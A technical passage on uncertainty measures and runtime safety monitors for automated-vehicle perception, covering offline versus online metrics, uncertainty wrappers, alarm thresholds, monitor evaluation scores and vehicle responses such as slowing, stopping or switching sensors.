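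Westhofen and colleagues then set out what each use requires of a metric:

| Use | Run-time capability | Validity (how closely it reflects real danger) |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the vehicle as it drives | Required | High |
| Choosing which data to record during a drive | Required | Medium |
| Searching stored data for critical cases | Not required | Medium |
| Evaluating a test | Depends on whether the evaluation is live | High |
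| Supporting a safety case (the argument that the vehicle is safe) | Not required | High |

A metric that selects which data to record must run in the vehicle, but it is still offline because its result does not affect the current drive.

To choose metrics for a particular use, experts list its requirements and rank them by importance. They then go through the requirements in that order, discarding every metric that fails one. If no metric is left, they relax a requirement or look for more metrics.

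Whether a measure is suitable depends on its use. Westhofen and colleagues assessed measures for analysing simulated left turns across oncoming traffic. Post-encroachment time was suitable because the analysis took place after each simulation, so the measure did not have to be computable at run time. Time to collision was unsuitable because simple motion models often predict no collision when two paths cross at slightly different times. For emergency braking behind another car, time to collision would be the suitable measure and post-encroachment time would not.

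In *Acceleration Based Collision Criticality Metric for Holistic Online Safety Assessment*, Popp criticises existing metrics for working only on recorded data or assessing only some kinds of manoeuvre. A metric that can run live may still be unsuitable for some online uses. *Criticality Metrics* lists one, meant mostly for highways, as able to run live "but not designed for active trajectory control".

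The review does not cover metrics for perception, and its requirements are hypotheses from experts. A yes-or-no property is also too coarse for neural networks, because the same measure may fit one computer but not another. The five questions therefore cover labels, people, time and capacity separately.

### Can offline metrics warn of a failing detector?

Khandal and Vidyarthi (2021), in *Exploring Credibility Scoring Metrics of Perception Systems for Autonomous Driving*, looked for metrics that could warn a vehicle when its detector is failing. They used YOLOv3 detectors trained on ordinary driving images and tested them on altered ones. In the first tests they added random noise, blur or both:

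| Alteration | Average confidence | Misclassification error | Flip probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.953 | 0.141 | 0 |
| Noise | 0.922 | 0.252 | 0.004 |
| Blur | 0.887 | 0.265 | 0.184 |
| Both | 0.858 | 0.269 | 0.184 |

Misclassification error is the share of results that are wrong, so measuring it requires labels. Flip probability is how often the output changes from one altered copy of an image to the next. It requires no labels, but the network has to run again on every copy. Confidence is available in the vehicle without extra computation.

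With both blur and noise, confidence fell by about 10 per cent while the error nearly doubled. Khandal and Vidyarthi suggest comparing confidence with a threshold in the vehicle, but an alarm set to detect blur could miss a detector that noise had made nearly as unreliable. In their results, noise raised the error almost as much as blur did, yet confidence fell only half as far, and flip probability hardly changed with noise. The figures are also averages over many images, so they don't show whether low confidence identifies the individual detections that are wrong.

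In further tests, Khandal and Vidyarthi added artificial weather at three strengths. Mean average precision fell from 0.793 in light fog to 0.165 in heavy fog, from 0.712 to 0.291 with sun flare, and from 0.890 to 0.595 with snow. Between light and heavy fog, average precision fell more for cyclists (from 0.809 to 0.140) than for pedestrians (from 0.856 to 0.406).

Khandal and Vidyarthi conclude that these metrics cannot run online as they stand, but can help engineers design ones that can. For example, the vehicle could require higher confidence to keep driving itself in fog, and otherwise hand over to the driver. Engineers would measure the effect of fog offline, with labels, so the vehicle would only have to recognise the fog. A robotaxi without a driver would need a different response.

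The artificial weather was crude. The snow was made by turning random pixels white, and each class scored the same in light and medium snow, so those two levels may not have differed. Newer evidence also suggests caution about using recordings to decide which conditions need a stricter limit. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) compared errors on recordings with failures in closed-loop tests with a vehicle. The two were moderately correlated (0.56), but none of the five alterations with the largest errors on recordings was among the five that caused the most failures.

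### Splitting a measure with an uncertainty wrapper

An uncertainty wrapper is a separate component that estimates how likely a network's output is to be wrong, without looking inside the network. The measure is computed partly during development and partly during operation. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (2019), from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, proposed the approach. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) applied it to pedestrian detection.

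The work during development has three steps:

1. Engineers run the detector on labelled images and record whether each result was right, along with conditions such as distance, rain and how much of the pedestrian is hidden.
2. Software builds a decision tree, a series of questions such as "Is the pedestrian more than 15 metres away?", that sorts the cases into groups with similar error rates.
3. Engineers sort a second set of labelled cases with the same tree, count the errors in each group and calculate an upper bound on its error rate.

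In operation, the vehicle measures the current conditions, follows the tree to a group and looks up that group's bound. This takes a few comparisons. A separate check tests whether the vehicle is where the bounds apply, for example by comparing its GPS position with the permitted area.

The second set of cases is necessary because the tree was built to fit the first, where a group may have few errors partly by luck. The second set must also represent the conditions in which the vehicle will drive. Gerber and colleagues varied the weather evenly in the first set so that the tree would include rare conditions, but they based the second on ten years of weather observations.

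The bound is higher than the observed error rate because a limited number of cases can look better than the detector really is. If a group of *n* independent cases contains no errors, the upper bound *u* at confidence level *C* is

$$u = 1 - (1-C)^{1/n}$$

With 1,000 cases and a confidence level of 95 per cent, this is 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.3 per cent. If the true error rate were higher than that, a run of 1,000 cases without an error would have a chance of less than 5 per cent. A similar calculation covers groups with errors, as in these hypothetical ones:

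| Group | Cases | Errors | Observed error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near, clear view | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.3% |
| Near, partly hidden | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 1.7% |
| Far, rain at night | 200 | 20 | 10% | 14% |

If the vehicle must slow down only when the error rate exceeds 2 per cent, it must slow down in the third group but not in the first two.

A small change in conditions can make the bound jump, because a pedestrian at 14.9 metres may belong to a different group from one at 15.1. Gerber and colleagues tested five smoother alternatives in simulation. The best, a random forest (an average over many trees), had a slightly lower Brier score, which measures overall error, than the single tree (0.119 compared with 0.122). But the part of the score that measures overconfidence was 0.059 for the forest and less than 0.000001 for the tree. For a safety limit, occasional jumps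 are a smaller problem than uncertainty estimates that are too low.

### What breaks the bound

The calculation assumes independent cases, but successive video images are not independent. Suppose the 1,000 cases are 50 images each of 20 pedestrians. If the detector recognises a pedestrian in one image, it will probably do so in the next. In the extreme case, there are only 20 independent cases, and the bound rises from 0.3 per cent to about 14 per cent. Gerber and colleagues kept images from the same sequence out of both the calibration and the evaluation data. This makes the evaluation fairer but doesn't make the images within a sequence independent. Engineers can count encounters instead of images, or take one image from each encounter.

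The cases must also come from the conditions the vehicle drives in. Bounds calculated for one city may be wrong in another, and an update to the detector makes all the bounds out of date. People then have to check whether the old labelled cases still represent the roads, and the software has to run the new detector on those cases.

Even with suitable data, the vehicle can choose the wrong group. Gerber and colleagues had the exact distance and weather from the simulator, but a real vehicle has to estimate them. If a dirty sensor fails to detect rain, the vehicle looks up a bound for dry weather. Missed pedestrians are a harder problem, because the vehicle cannot measure the distance to someone it has not detected. Engineers should group these cases only by conditions that the vehicle can measure without detecting the pedestrian, such as light and weather.

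Labelling errors matter more as the bound gets smaller. If the detector missed three pedestrians who were also left unlabelled, a group with no recorded errors would actually have three, and its bound would rise from 0.3 to about 0.8 per cent.

The confidence level applies to each group separately. With 20 groups at 95 per cent, we could expect one bound to be too low. Gerber and colleagues used 99.99 per cent, which makes this unlikely but raises the bound for 1,000 cases without errors to 0.9 per cent. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) used 99.9 per cent and required at least 200 cases in each group. With 200 cases and no errors, the bound at that level is 3.4 per cent, so strict limits need larger groups.

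Each bound is an average over its group, so a group with a bound of 0.3 per cent may still contain a few wheelchair users whom the detector nearly always misses.

### Servers as a middle place

An online measure can run on a server instead of in the vehicle, provided the result comes back in time. The server can be much more powerful than the vehicle's computer.

Sharma and colleagues compared an onboard Jetson computer with a remote server in simulated emergency braking. The largest version of the YOLO11 detector took 126 milliseconds per image on the Jetson and 29 on the server, or 51 with a typical network delay of 22 milliseconds. The Jetson had to use a smaller, less accurate version, which took 95 milliseconds. The vehicle using the server detected obstacles almost 20 metres earlier and braked sooner.

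On a slow connection, with delays of 55 to 65 milliseconds, most of this advantage disappeared, and a truck at 60 miles an hour braked too late. With the rarest and longest delays, trucks braked too late even at 40 miles an hour. The simulations did not include a complete loss of connection. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), the vehicle does the computing itself whenever no server is in range or the predicted delay is too long. A vehicle that uses a server for safety therefore still needs a sufficient check on board.

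The amount of data is another limit. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) reports that its test vehicle's sensors produce 33.3 gigabytes per kilometre. At 50 kilometres an hour, sending all of it would take about 3.7 gigabits a second. The compressed images that Sharma and colleagues used were 20 kilobytes each, so sending 60 a second from a vehicle's six cameras would take about 10 megabits a second. But at 29 milliseconds per image, processing them would keep almost two server processors busy.

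Servers are better suited to slower decisions and to measures that combine data from many vehicles. Aslam and colleagues put their monitors in the vehicle and add a remote centre that oversees the fleet. A server could, for example, detect that several vehicles are reporting unfamiliar images on the same street and direct other vehicles around it.

### Placing the measures

In the hypothetical vehicle, a pass with five query groups, as in GroupEnsemble, and a feature-density check on the front camera would together take about 60 milliseconds, plus the time for clustering. That would leave less than 40 milliseconds in each cycle for other work on the same processor.

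| Measure | Place | Deciding reason | Would a faster chip change the place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the class scores | Vehicle | It needs no extra pass | No, it already fits |
| Disagreement between five query groups | Vehicle | It adds about 7 milliseconds plus clustering | No, it already fits |
| Feature density | Vehicle, front camera only | Checking all six cameras would exceed the cycle | Yes, it could cover all six |
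| Ten-pass dropout | Server, for decisions such as overtaking | It takes 400 milliseconds in the vehicle | Yes, it could move into the vehicle |
| Share of unfamiliar images on each street | Server | It needs data from many vehicles, but can change routes the same day | No |
| Uncertainty wrapper | Built offline, looked up in the vehicle | Counting errors needs labels, but looking up a bound does not | No |
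| Average entropy over a whole drive | Offline | It cannot change any action on that drive | No |
| Expected calibration error and miss rate | Offline | They need labels | No |
| Disagreement between labellers | Offline | Several people must judge the same object | No |

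## Testing a runtime monitor and setting its alarm threshold

A runtime monitor compares the perception system's uncertainty score with a threshold and raises an alarm when the score crosses it. The vehicle may then slow down or stop. A more sensitive threshold catches more failures but also causes more false alarms. Engineers can measure both on labelled recordings before anyone relies on the alarm.

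### What a monitor watches

A monitor can check the image before the network processes it. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built an input monitor that measures an image's brightness, saturation, entropy (here, how varied the pixels are) and amount of edges. They set limits for each property from the training images, for example by excluding the most extreme 1 per cent of values. The monitor rejects an image if any of the four values is outside its limits. This works for fog or a faulty camera, but it can miss a pedestrian in an unusual costume, who hardly changes the image's brightness.

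Other monitors check the network's internal activity. A box-abstraction monitor stores the range of values each feature takes during correct detections in training. If a feature was always between 0.2 and 0.9, a value of 1.3 triggers an alarm. Dario and colleagues took these features from each detected box, so their monitor cannot check areas where the detector finds no object. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) instead summarised the activity over the whole scene, which can contain signs of a missed object.

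An output monitor checks the detections themselves. One method that Ferreira and colleagues describe looks for flicker, because a real object should not keep appearing and disappearing in successive images. Such checks need no access to the network's internals, but looking for flicker cannot reveal a pedestrian whom the detector misses in every image.

Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) conclude in their survey, *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, that no single monitor covers all the risks.

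### Diagnostic coverage

Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous faults that a monitor detects. The term comes from ISO 26262, a safety standard for the electronics and software in road vehicles. Aravantinos and Schlicht consider it a more promising test than checking whether each uncertainty value is realistic. To measure it, engineers choose thresholds for the faults they have listed, run the monitor on a test set, and count the faults it catches and misses. If the detector misses a nearby pedestrian in 200 test images and the monitor raises an alarm in 180 of them, its coverage is 90 per cent.

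Coverage does not account for false alarms, so a monitor that always raises an alarm has a coverage of 100 per cent. Yatbaz and colleagues used a simple monitor based on the detector's highest confidence score. It caught 98 per cent of the scenes with a missed object, but also raised an alarm in 99 per cent of the scenes without one.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three scores that together cover both kinds of mistake. In the simplest version, every image is either right or wrong, and each score is a share of all images:

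- Safety gain is the share where the detector was wrong and the monitor raised an alarm.
- Residual hazard is the share where the detector was wrong and the monitor raised no alarm.
- Availability cost is the share where the detector was right but the monitor raised an alarm anyway.

Suppose the 200 images with a missed pedestrian are part of a test set of 10,000, and the monitor also raises an alarm in 490 of the other 9,800. The safety gain is then 0.018, the residual hazard 0.002 and the availability cost 0.049. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the detector's error rate, 0.02, whichever monitor is used. The monitor catches 90 per cent of the errors and has a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, but only 180 of its 670 alarms, or 27 per cent, are justified.

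The general version replaces right and wrong with what happens afterwards. Let *S* be a safety score for the rest of the drive, and *M* a score for how much of its task the vehicle completes. Averaged over the test cases,

$$\text{Safety gain} = S_{\text{with monitor}} - S_{\text{without monitor}}$$

$$\text{Residual hazard} = S_{\text{perfect perception}} - S_{\text{with monitor}}$$

$$\text{Availability cost} = M_{\text{without monitor}} - M_{\text{with monitor}}$$

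In this version, the safety gain can be negative. A vehicle that brakes hard on a motorway because of a false alarm may cause a crash that would not have happened without the monitor.

### When good error detection makes a poor monitor

Guerin and colleagues computed both versions for the same monitor in the CARLA driving simulator. A car drove along a city street until a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. The monitor stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or if boxes changed implausibly from one image to the next. The 53 runs included 12 kinds of image fault, such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels.

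| What the scores count | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors, image by image | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught 76 per cent of the image errors and raised a false alarm in about 9 per cent of the correct images. However, it prevented only half of the accidents and cut driving time by 80 per cent. Each run lasted up to 220 images, and a single alarm stopped the car for the rest of it. If false alarms occurred independently at the measured rate, the first would come after about 12 images on average.

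Only about eight of the runs would have ended in an accident without the monitor, so "half" is a rough estimate. The simulated car also stopped instantly, whereas a real one would need time to brake.

A score that averages over all thresholds, such as AUROC, can also favour a monitor that misses more errors at the threshold in use. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, compared four monitors that predict whether a detector has missed an object. On the KITTI street images, with a DETR detector, their own monitor had the highest AUROC, at 0.912, but missed 21 per cent of the images with errors. A simpler monitor had an AUROC of 0.891 and missed only 6 per cent. A different threshold might have reversed this result. A vehicle uses one threshold at a time, so an assessor needs the results at that threshold.

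### A monitor with rules that people can read

The fuzzy-rule monitor in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* predicts errors from driving conditions. Its inputs are the weather, the type of road, the time of day, and measures of image quality such as brightness, contrast and blur. During training, software also receives a record of whether the detector missed an object in each image. It processes the images one at a time:

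1. It predicts whether the detector failed, then compares the prediction with the record to keep a running accuracy.
2. If the conditions resemble an existing group, called a data cloud, it updates that cloud. Otherwise it starts a new one.
3. It merges or removes clouds that contribute little to the predictions.
4. When the accuracy is high enough, it saves the rules and notifies a person to review them.

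Each cloud has a prototype *p*, which is its typical set of conditions. How strongly new conditions *o* belong to the cloud depends on their distance from the prototype, with σ for the cloud's spread:

$$\mu(o) = \frac{1}{1 + \lVert o-p \rVert^2/\sigma^2}$$

Membership is 1 at the prototype, 0.5 at a distance of σ and 0.2 at 2σ. Each cloud's rule has the form "if the conditions are like this prototype, then calculate the failure score with this formula".

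The researchers started with 10,000 street images from BDD100K, a public driving data set, and used YOLOv5x6 as the detector. After removing images with undefined conditions, they used 6,127 for training and 2,626 for validation. The software found ten clouds, and the rules for two of them predicted unreliable detection. The prototypes of these two clouds were a dark city street on a clear night and a city street on an overcast day.

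People can look at an example image from each cloud, check whether the cloud's rule makes sense, and see how often the detector failed in it. They can also write the unreliable conditions into the ODD as exclusions. But the published exclusions give exact values, such as a brightness of 18.167, instead of ranges, so a reader cannot tell which levels of darkness they cover.

The reviewer also receives a risk estimate. In the remaining eight clouds, the rate of missed objects was 0.23. The study assumes a stopped car every 500 metres and a speed of 40 kilometres an hour, which gives about 0.0005 dangerous misses per image, or about 18 an hour at 10 images a second. The estimate counts each dangerous miss as a crash, although a crash in the study's scenario requires misses in 14 consecutive images. It is therefore far too pessimistic to show whether the vehicle is safe, and the study leaves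 that judgement to a safety expert.

### How the fuzzy-rule monitor performed

The study compared its monitor with random alarms and three standard classifiers. One test counted every missed object as an error, and the other counted only hazardous misses, where the detector failed to find a stopped car in the vehicle's path.

| Monitor | Gain, any miss | Hazard, any miss | Cost, any miss | Gain, hazardous | Hazard, hazardous | Cost, hazardous |
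|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.236 | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 0.185 | 0.290 | 0.208 | 0.0022 | 0.0035 | 0.391 |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.206 | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.396 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.442 | 0.050 | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.018 | 0.397 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 |

Gain and hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor, because the detector and the images were the same. But when any missed object counts as an error, the totals range from 0.396 to 0.475. Except for the random alarms, the figures are consistent with 1,088 images containing a missed object, divided by 2,626 images for some monitors and 2,291 for others. Comparing the share of errors each monitor caught is therefore safer, because that share does not depend on the total number of images.

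The fuzzy rules caught about 4 per cent of the errors, compared with 47 per cent for the decision tree. They raised only about 84 alarms, of which 46 (55 per cent) were justified. Alarms on randomly chosen images would have been justified nearly as often, because the detector had missed an object in 41 to 47 per cent of all images.

The figures are consistent with 13 hazardous misses. The fuzzy rules caught none, and the neural network caught 11 but raised false alarms in 77 per cent of the other images. Thirteen cases are too few for a precise comparison. A monitor that catches 20 per cent of such misses in the long run would still catch none in about one of every 18 tests of this size.

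The study concludes that its monitor improved safety more than the others while keeping the system available. Its numbers support only the claim about availability. It attributes the low safety gain to the restricted ODD leaving little to improve, but the detector still missed objects in more than 40 per cent of the images. The rules may still help people decide where to allow driving, but this test gives no reason to rely on them as an alarm.

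### Combining monitors

In April 2026, Dario and colleagues used the same three scores to compare monitors for a camera system that finds the runway as an aircraft lands. The task is simpler than driving because each image contains one runway. The detector was wrong on 20 per cent of the 2,212 test images. They tested the input monitor, the box-abstraction monitor and one that checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the ODD. The last two columns are calculated from their scores.

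| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors caught | Images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 21% |
| Input | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| Internal | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 11% |
| ODD and internal | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 37% | 28% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 41% |

Dario and colleagues point out that the monitors complement each other, since their combined gain is nearly the sum of their separate gains. But all three together rejected 41 per cent of the images and caught only 48 per cent of the errors, while rejecting the same share of images at random would catch about 41 per cent. On these ordinary images, only the internal monitor was much better than chance.

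The input monitor was more useful on images altered with blur, fog or noise, though partly because it rejected so many of them. With medium defocus blur, it caught every error by rejecting every image. With medium frosted-glass blur, it caught only 16 per cent of the errors. Under heavy noise, the detector was wrong on 82 per cent of the images, and the internal monitor caught only 6 per cent of those errors. Dario and colleagues consider the loss of availability too high for use in safety-critical systems.

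### False alarms per hour

A false-alarm rate that looks low per image can still produce many false alarms an hour. The hypothetical vehicle makes 10 decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour. If 0.1 per cent of them cause a false alarm, there are 36 false alarms an hour, or one every 100 seconds. Limiting false alarms to one every ten hours of driving would require a rate of about 0.0003 per cent.

Published monitors are far from even the 0.1 per cent. In October 2026, Yatbaz and colleagues tested theirs on 6,019 labelled moments from nuScenes, using a lidar detector that missed at least one road user ahead in 15 per cent of them. The table shows their best monitor's false alarm rate at several levels of coverage, and what that rate would mean for the hypothetical vehicle if the vehicle's detector failed as often.

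| Errors caught | False alarm rate | Images with a false alarm per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | about 7,300 |
| 80% | 50.2% | about 15,300 |
| 90% | 64.2% | about 19,600 |
| 95% | 75.9% | about 23,200 |

These rates were measured with thresholds fitted to the test data, so a threshold chosen beforehand could do worse. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend using the monitor to support other evidence rather than as an alarm on its own.

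An assessor should also check how a paper defines "false positive rate at 95 per cent". Yatbaz and colleagues use it for the share of good scenes that trigger an alarm when the monitor catches 95 per cent of the errors. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar images pass, then reports the share of unfamiliar images that also pass, which is a rate of missed alarms rather than false alarms.

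### Requiring several alarms in a row

Engineers can reduce false alarms by having the vehicle react only after several alarms in a row. If each image had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, two in a row would happen about once in 28 hours, and three in a row about once in 28,000 hours.

But successive images are not independent. A reflection on a wet road that causes a false alarm in one image will probably still be there in the next. Suppose the chance of another false alarm right after one is 70 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. The 36 images with a false alarm then form about 11 separate episodes an hour, many of them lasting several images. The table counts each episode once.

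| Alarms required in a row | Added delay | Distance at 50 km/h | False alarms per hour if independent | With 70% repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 11 |
| 2 | 100 ms | 1.4 m | 0.036 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 200 ms | 2.8 m | 0.00004 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 400 ms | 5.6 m | practically 0 | 2.6 |

If a false alarm has a 70 per cent chance of repeating in the next frame, requiring three alarms in a row only halves the number of false alarms. The 70 per cent is invented, so engineers have to measure the real figure by replaying long, continuous recordings and counting episodes of false alarms. The nuScenes labels are unsuitable for this because they cover only two frames a second and each scene lasts only 20 seconds.

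The delay from waiting for three alarms matters most at short range. As calculated earlier, a vehicle at 50 kilometres an hour has 0.28 seconds before it must brake for a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, and the wait uses 0.2 seconds of that.

Waiting for several alarms before reacting also lowers coverage. Suppose a fault lasts for five images and the monitor has an independent 80 per cent chance of catching it in each. At least one alarm is almost certain, but the chance of three in a row is 72 per cent. If the vehicle instead reacts to any three alarms within the five images, the chance rises to 94 per cent, but more false alarms get through than with three in a row.

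A monitor can also learn from a sequence of images instead of counting alarms. Yatbaz and colleagues gave their monitor images from four successive moments spanning 1.5 seconds. AUROC rose from 0.686 with a single moment to 0.704 with four, and the false alarm rate at 95 per cent coverage fell from 81.8 to 75.9 per cent.

### Who chooses the threshold

The choice depends on how bad a missed fault is compared with a false alarm. If these have costs *C*<sub>miss</sub> and *C*<sub>false</sub>, and *p* is the probability of a fault, an alarm is worthwhile when

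$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a missed fault is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the vehicle should react when the probability of a fault is above 1 per cent. If it is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.1 per cent. These thresholds are valid only if the probabilities are calibrated. With other scores, engineers have to try several thresholds on recordings and add up the harm from missed faults and false alarms at each one.

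Safety engineers set the weight and severity of each error in the hazard analysis. The vehicle's response to an alarm also matters, because a false alarm that slows the vehicle slightly is much less harmful than one that stops it on a motorway. An engineer may therefore set a sensitive threshold for slowing down and a stricter one for stopping.

As with the release decision, the developer should not be the only judge. Ferreira and colleagues describe a proposed approval process for self-driving vehicles in which an applicant asks for approval, an assessor examines the vehicle, and a public authority sets the requirements and decides. In such a process, the developer could propose a threshold and the authority could set the minimum coverage. The assessor could then test the threshold on recordings the developer had not used to choose it.

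### Failures missing from the tuning data

A threshold that works for known failures may not work for new ones. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) built a monitor that rejects images in which a detector has probably missed a person. The monitor compares the detector's features with those of DINO, a general-purpose image model. They set the threshold to give a 5 per cent false alarm rate on everyday photographs and left it unchanged for other kinds of images.

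On new everyday photographs, the detector found 64.3 per cent of the people in all images and 84.5 per cent of those in images the monitor accepted. In accepted images with rain, snow or fog, it found only 71.4 per cent. The average over six unfamiliar kinds of images was 34.2 per cent, but five of the six were drawings, paintings, tattoos and the like, so the weather result is the most relevant to driving.

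The scooter rider, whom the detector confidently misclassified, is even harder to catch. If engineers tune the alarm threshold on pedestrians the detector missed in rain or darkness, where its scores were uncertain, the alarm will not catch such an error. A threshold low enough to catch it would also set off the alarm for most real pedestrians.

Engineers can test for part of this problem by withholding one kind of failure. For example, they can choose the threshold without any fog images and then measure coverage in fog. If coverage falls sharply, they should expect a similar drop for other conditions they have not recorded.

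## Programming the vehicle's own response to high uncertainty

The vehicle itself has to respond first to an alarm, because at 50 kilometres an hour it travels 14 metres in the first second, before any person could work out what is wrong. Engineers decide before release what the vehicle will do at each level of uncertainty.

### Five responses and their costs

The table lists the main responses from mildest to most severe.

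| Response | Example | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Widen the safety margins | Keep a longer gap to the car in front | Other drivers cut into the gap; a narrow street may leave no way through |
| Slow down | Drop from 50 to 30 km/h | A few seconds; drivers behind must brake too |
| Rely on another sensor or model | Ignore the camera's objects and use the lidar's | The vehicle loses correct detections from the source it ignores |
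| Switch to a simpler perception path | Detect objects by their shape alone | The vehicle knows less about each object and may have to drive slowly |
| Stop | Brake to a standstill in the lane | A blocked lane, a possible rear-end crash and an interrupted trip |

Slowing down shortens the braking distance considerably and delays the vehicle only slightly. With a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the braking distance is 16 metres from 50 kilometres an hour but only 6 metres from 30. A false alarm that keeps the vehicle at the lower speed for ten seconds delays it by about four seconds.

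The separate alarm thresholds for slowing and stopping can be part of a longer sequence. *Defensive Perception* (Vogt, Buehler and Schutera, 2023) proposes a notification at the first threshold, a lower speed at the next and a transition to a safe state at the last. Its score is the average uncertainty of all pixels in the image, so it suits gradual changes such as nightfall or rain. If a pedestrian covers 0.5 per cent of the image and the uncertainty of those pixels rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the average rises by only 0.004. Responding to a single pedestrian therefore requires a score for that part of the image.

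A vehicle's response should depend on the possible harm as well as the uncertainty. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada et al., 2026) describes a method that bases the safety distance on both, with separate severities for frontal and side collisions. A vehicle could then leave more room around a cyclist than around a traffic cone detected with equal uncertainty.

### Four patterns for using an uncertainty estimate

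Groß and colleagues describe four software patterns for turning an estimate into a response. Their example is the following distance described earlier, which depends on the leading vehicle's grip. If both vehicles travel at speed *v*, the smallest safe gap is

$$d = v\rho + \frac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v+a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v^2}{2g\mu}$$

Here ρ is the follower's reaction time, *a* its possible acceleration during that time and *b* its braking rate. The leader's friction coefficient is μ, and *g* is acceleration due to gravity. The first three terms are the follower's stopping distance, and the last is the leader's braking distance. Estimating μ too low is more dangerous than estimating it too high.

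An *uncertainty supervisor* receives one value of μ and the probability that this value is too low. If that probability exceeds a limit, the supervisor replaces the value with the worst case, 1.1. A *safety margin selector* receives the whole probability distribution and picks the lowest value that keeps the probability within the limit. Each pattern also has an adaptive version, in which the limit depends on the situation. Groß and colleagues allow a probability of 1 in 100,000 when a driver is supervising and 1 in a million otherwise.

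Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 70 kilometres an hour on dry asphalt, and the network estimates μ at 0.80. The follower reacts in 0.1 seconds, might be accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, and brakes at 6.4. The braking rate is an assumption, but it fits the average gaps Groß and colleagues report. The supervisor receives a value of 0.90, which is the estimate plus a fixed margin of 0.10.

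| Standard deviation of the estimate | Limit | Gap with supervisor | Gap with margin selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 in a million | 10.7 m | 10.6 m |
| 0.02 | 1 in 100,000 | 10.7 m | 10.3 m |
| 0.05 | 1 in a million | 14.6 m | 13.5 m |
| 0.08 | 1 in a million | 14.6 m | 14.6 m |

Without an estimate, the follower would always need 14.6 metres. In the first row, the selector adds 4.75 standard deviations to the estimate, which gives a μ of about 0.895 and saves 4 metres. In the third row, the supervisor rejects the estimate, while the selector can still use part of it. In the last row, the estimate is too uncertain to help either.

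Groß and colleagues simulated a mix of weather and speeds and found an average gap of 14.7 metres with the worst-case assumption. The supervisor reduced it to 12.6 metres and the margin selector to 10.6. The adaptive versions each saved only about another 0.3 metres. With a reaction time of 0.8 seconds, the best pattern again saved 4.3 metres, but the worst-case gap was 33.4 metres.

These savings depend on very small probabilities being correct. The simulation took them from an assumed normal distribution and did not use a real friction estimator. Engineers would need about three million independent, error-free test cases to show from testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that an error is rarer than 1 in a million. A slightly overconfident estimator would shorten the gap just when the leader can brake hard.

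A vehicle also has to deal with several uncertain values at once. Engineers can give each value a share of the acceptable uncertainty, but one value may exceed its share while another stays well below its own. Groß and colleagues suggest combining the uncertainties first and applying the limit to the resulting safe distance.

### When wider margins leave no way through

Margins that grow with uncertainty can fill the whole road. A planner that must satisfy them all may then find no permitted path, often in the situations where it most needs one. Xu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline*, avoid this by calculating the risk before planning begins. For a predicted clearance *m* and a combined position uncertainty σ, the collision probability is

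$$P = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a clearance of 2 metres, the probability is 0.003 per cent if σ is 0.5 metres and 2.3 per cent if σ is 1 metre. Their limit is 1 per cent, so in the second case the vehicle gives way. The software marks the area that the other vehicle is likely to cross and leaves the planner a simple rectangle of lane in front of it. A path to a point inside that rectangle always exists.

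In simulations of an intersection without traffic lights, this method had no collisions. A planner that ignored uncertainty collided in 36 per cent of runs, and one that handled the probabilities during planning collided in 10 per cent. The method covers uncertainty about the other driver's intentions, the predicted path and the positions of both vehicles, but not road users the detector has missed.

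### The Connected Dependability Cage

The middle responses in the table need a second source of perception. Aslam and colleagues, at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany, designed the Connected Dependability Cage to choose between sources while the vehicle drives. Their April 2026 description has five main parts:

- **Function monitor.** Several AI models, which may use different sensors, each produce a list of objects. The monitor calculates a safe zone around the vehicle from its speed, steering angle, braking distance and size. Within this zone, it compares the objects' classes, distances and dimensions. If the differences exceed limits from the hazard analysis, it raises a flag.
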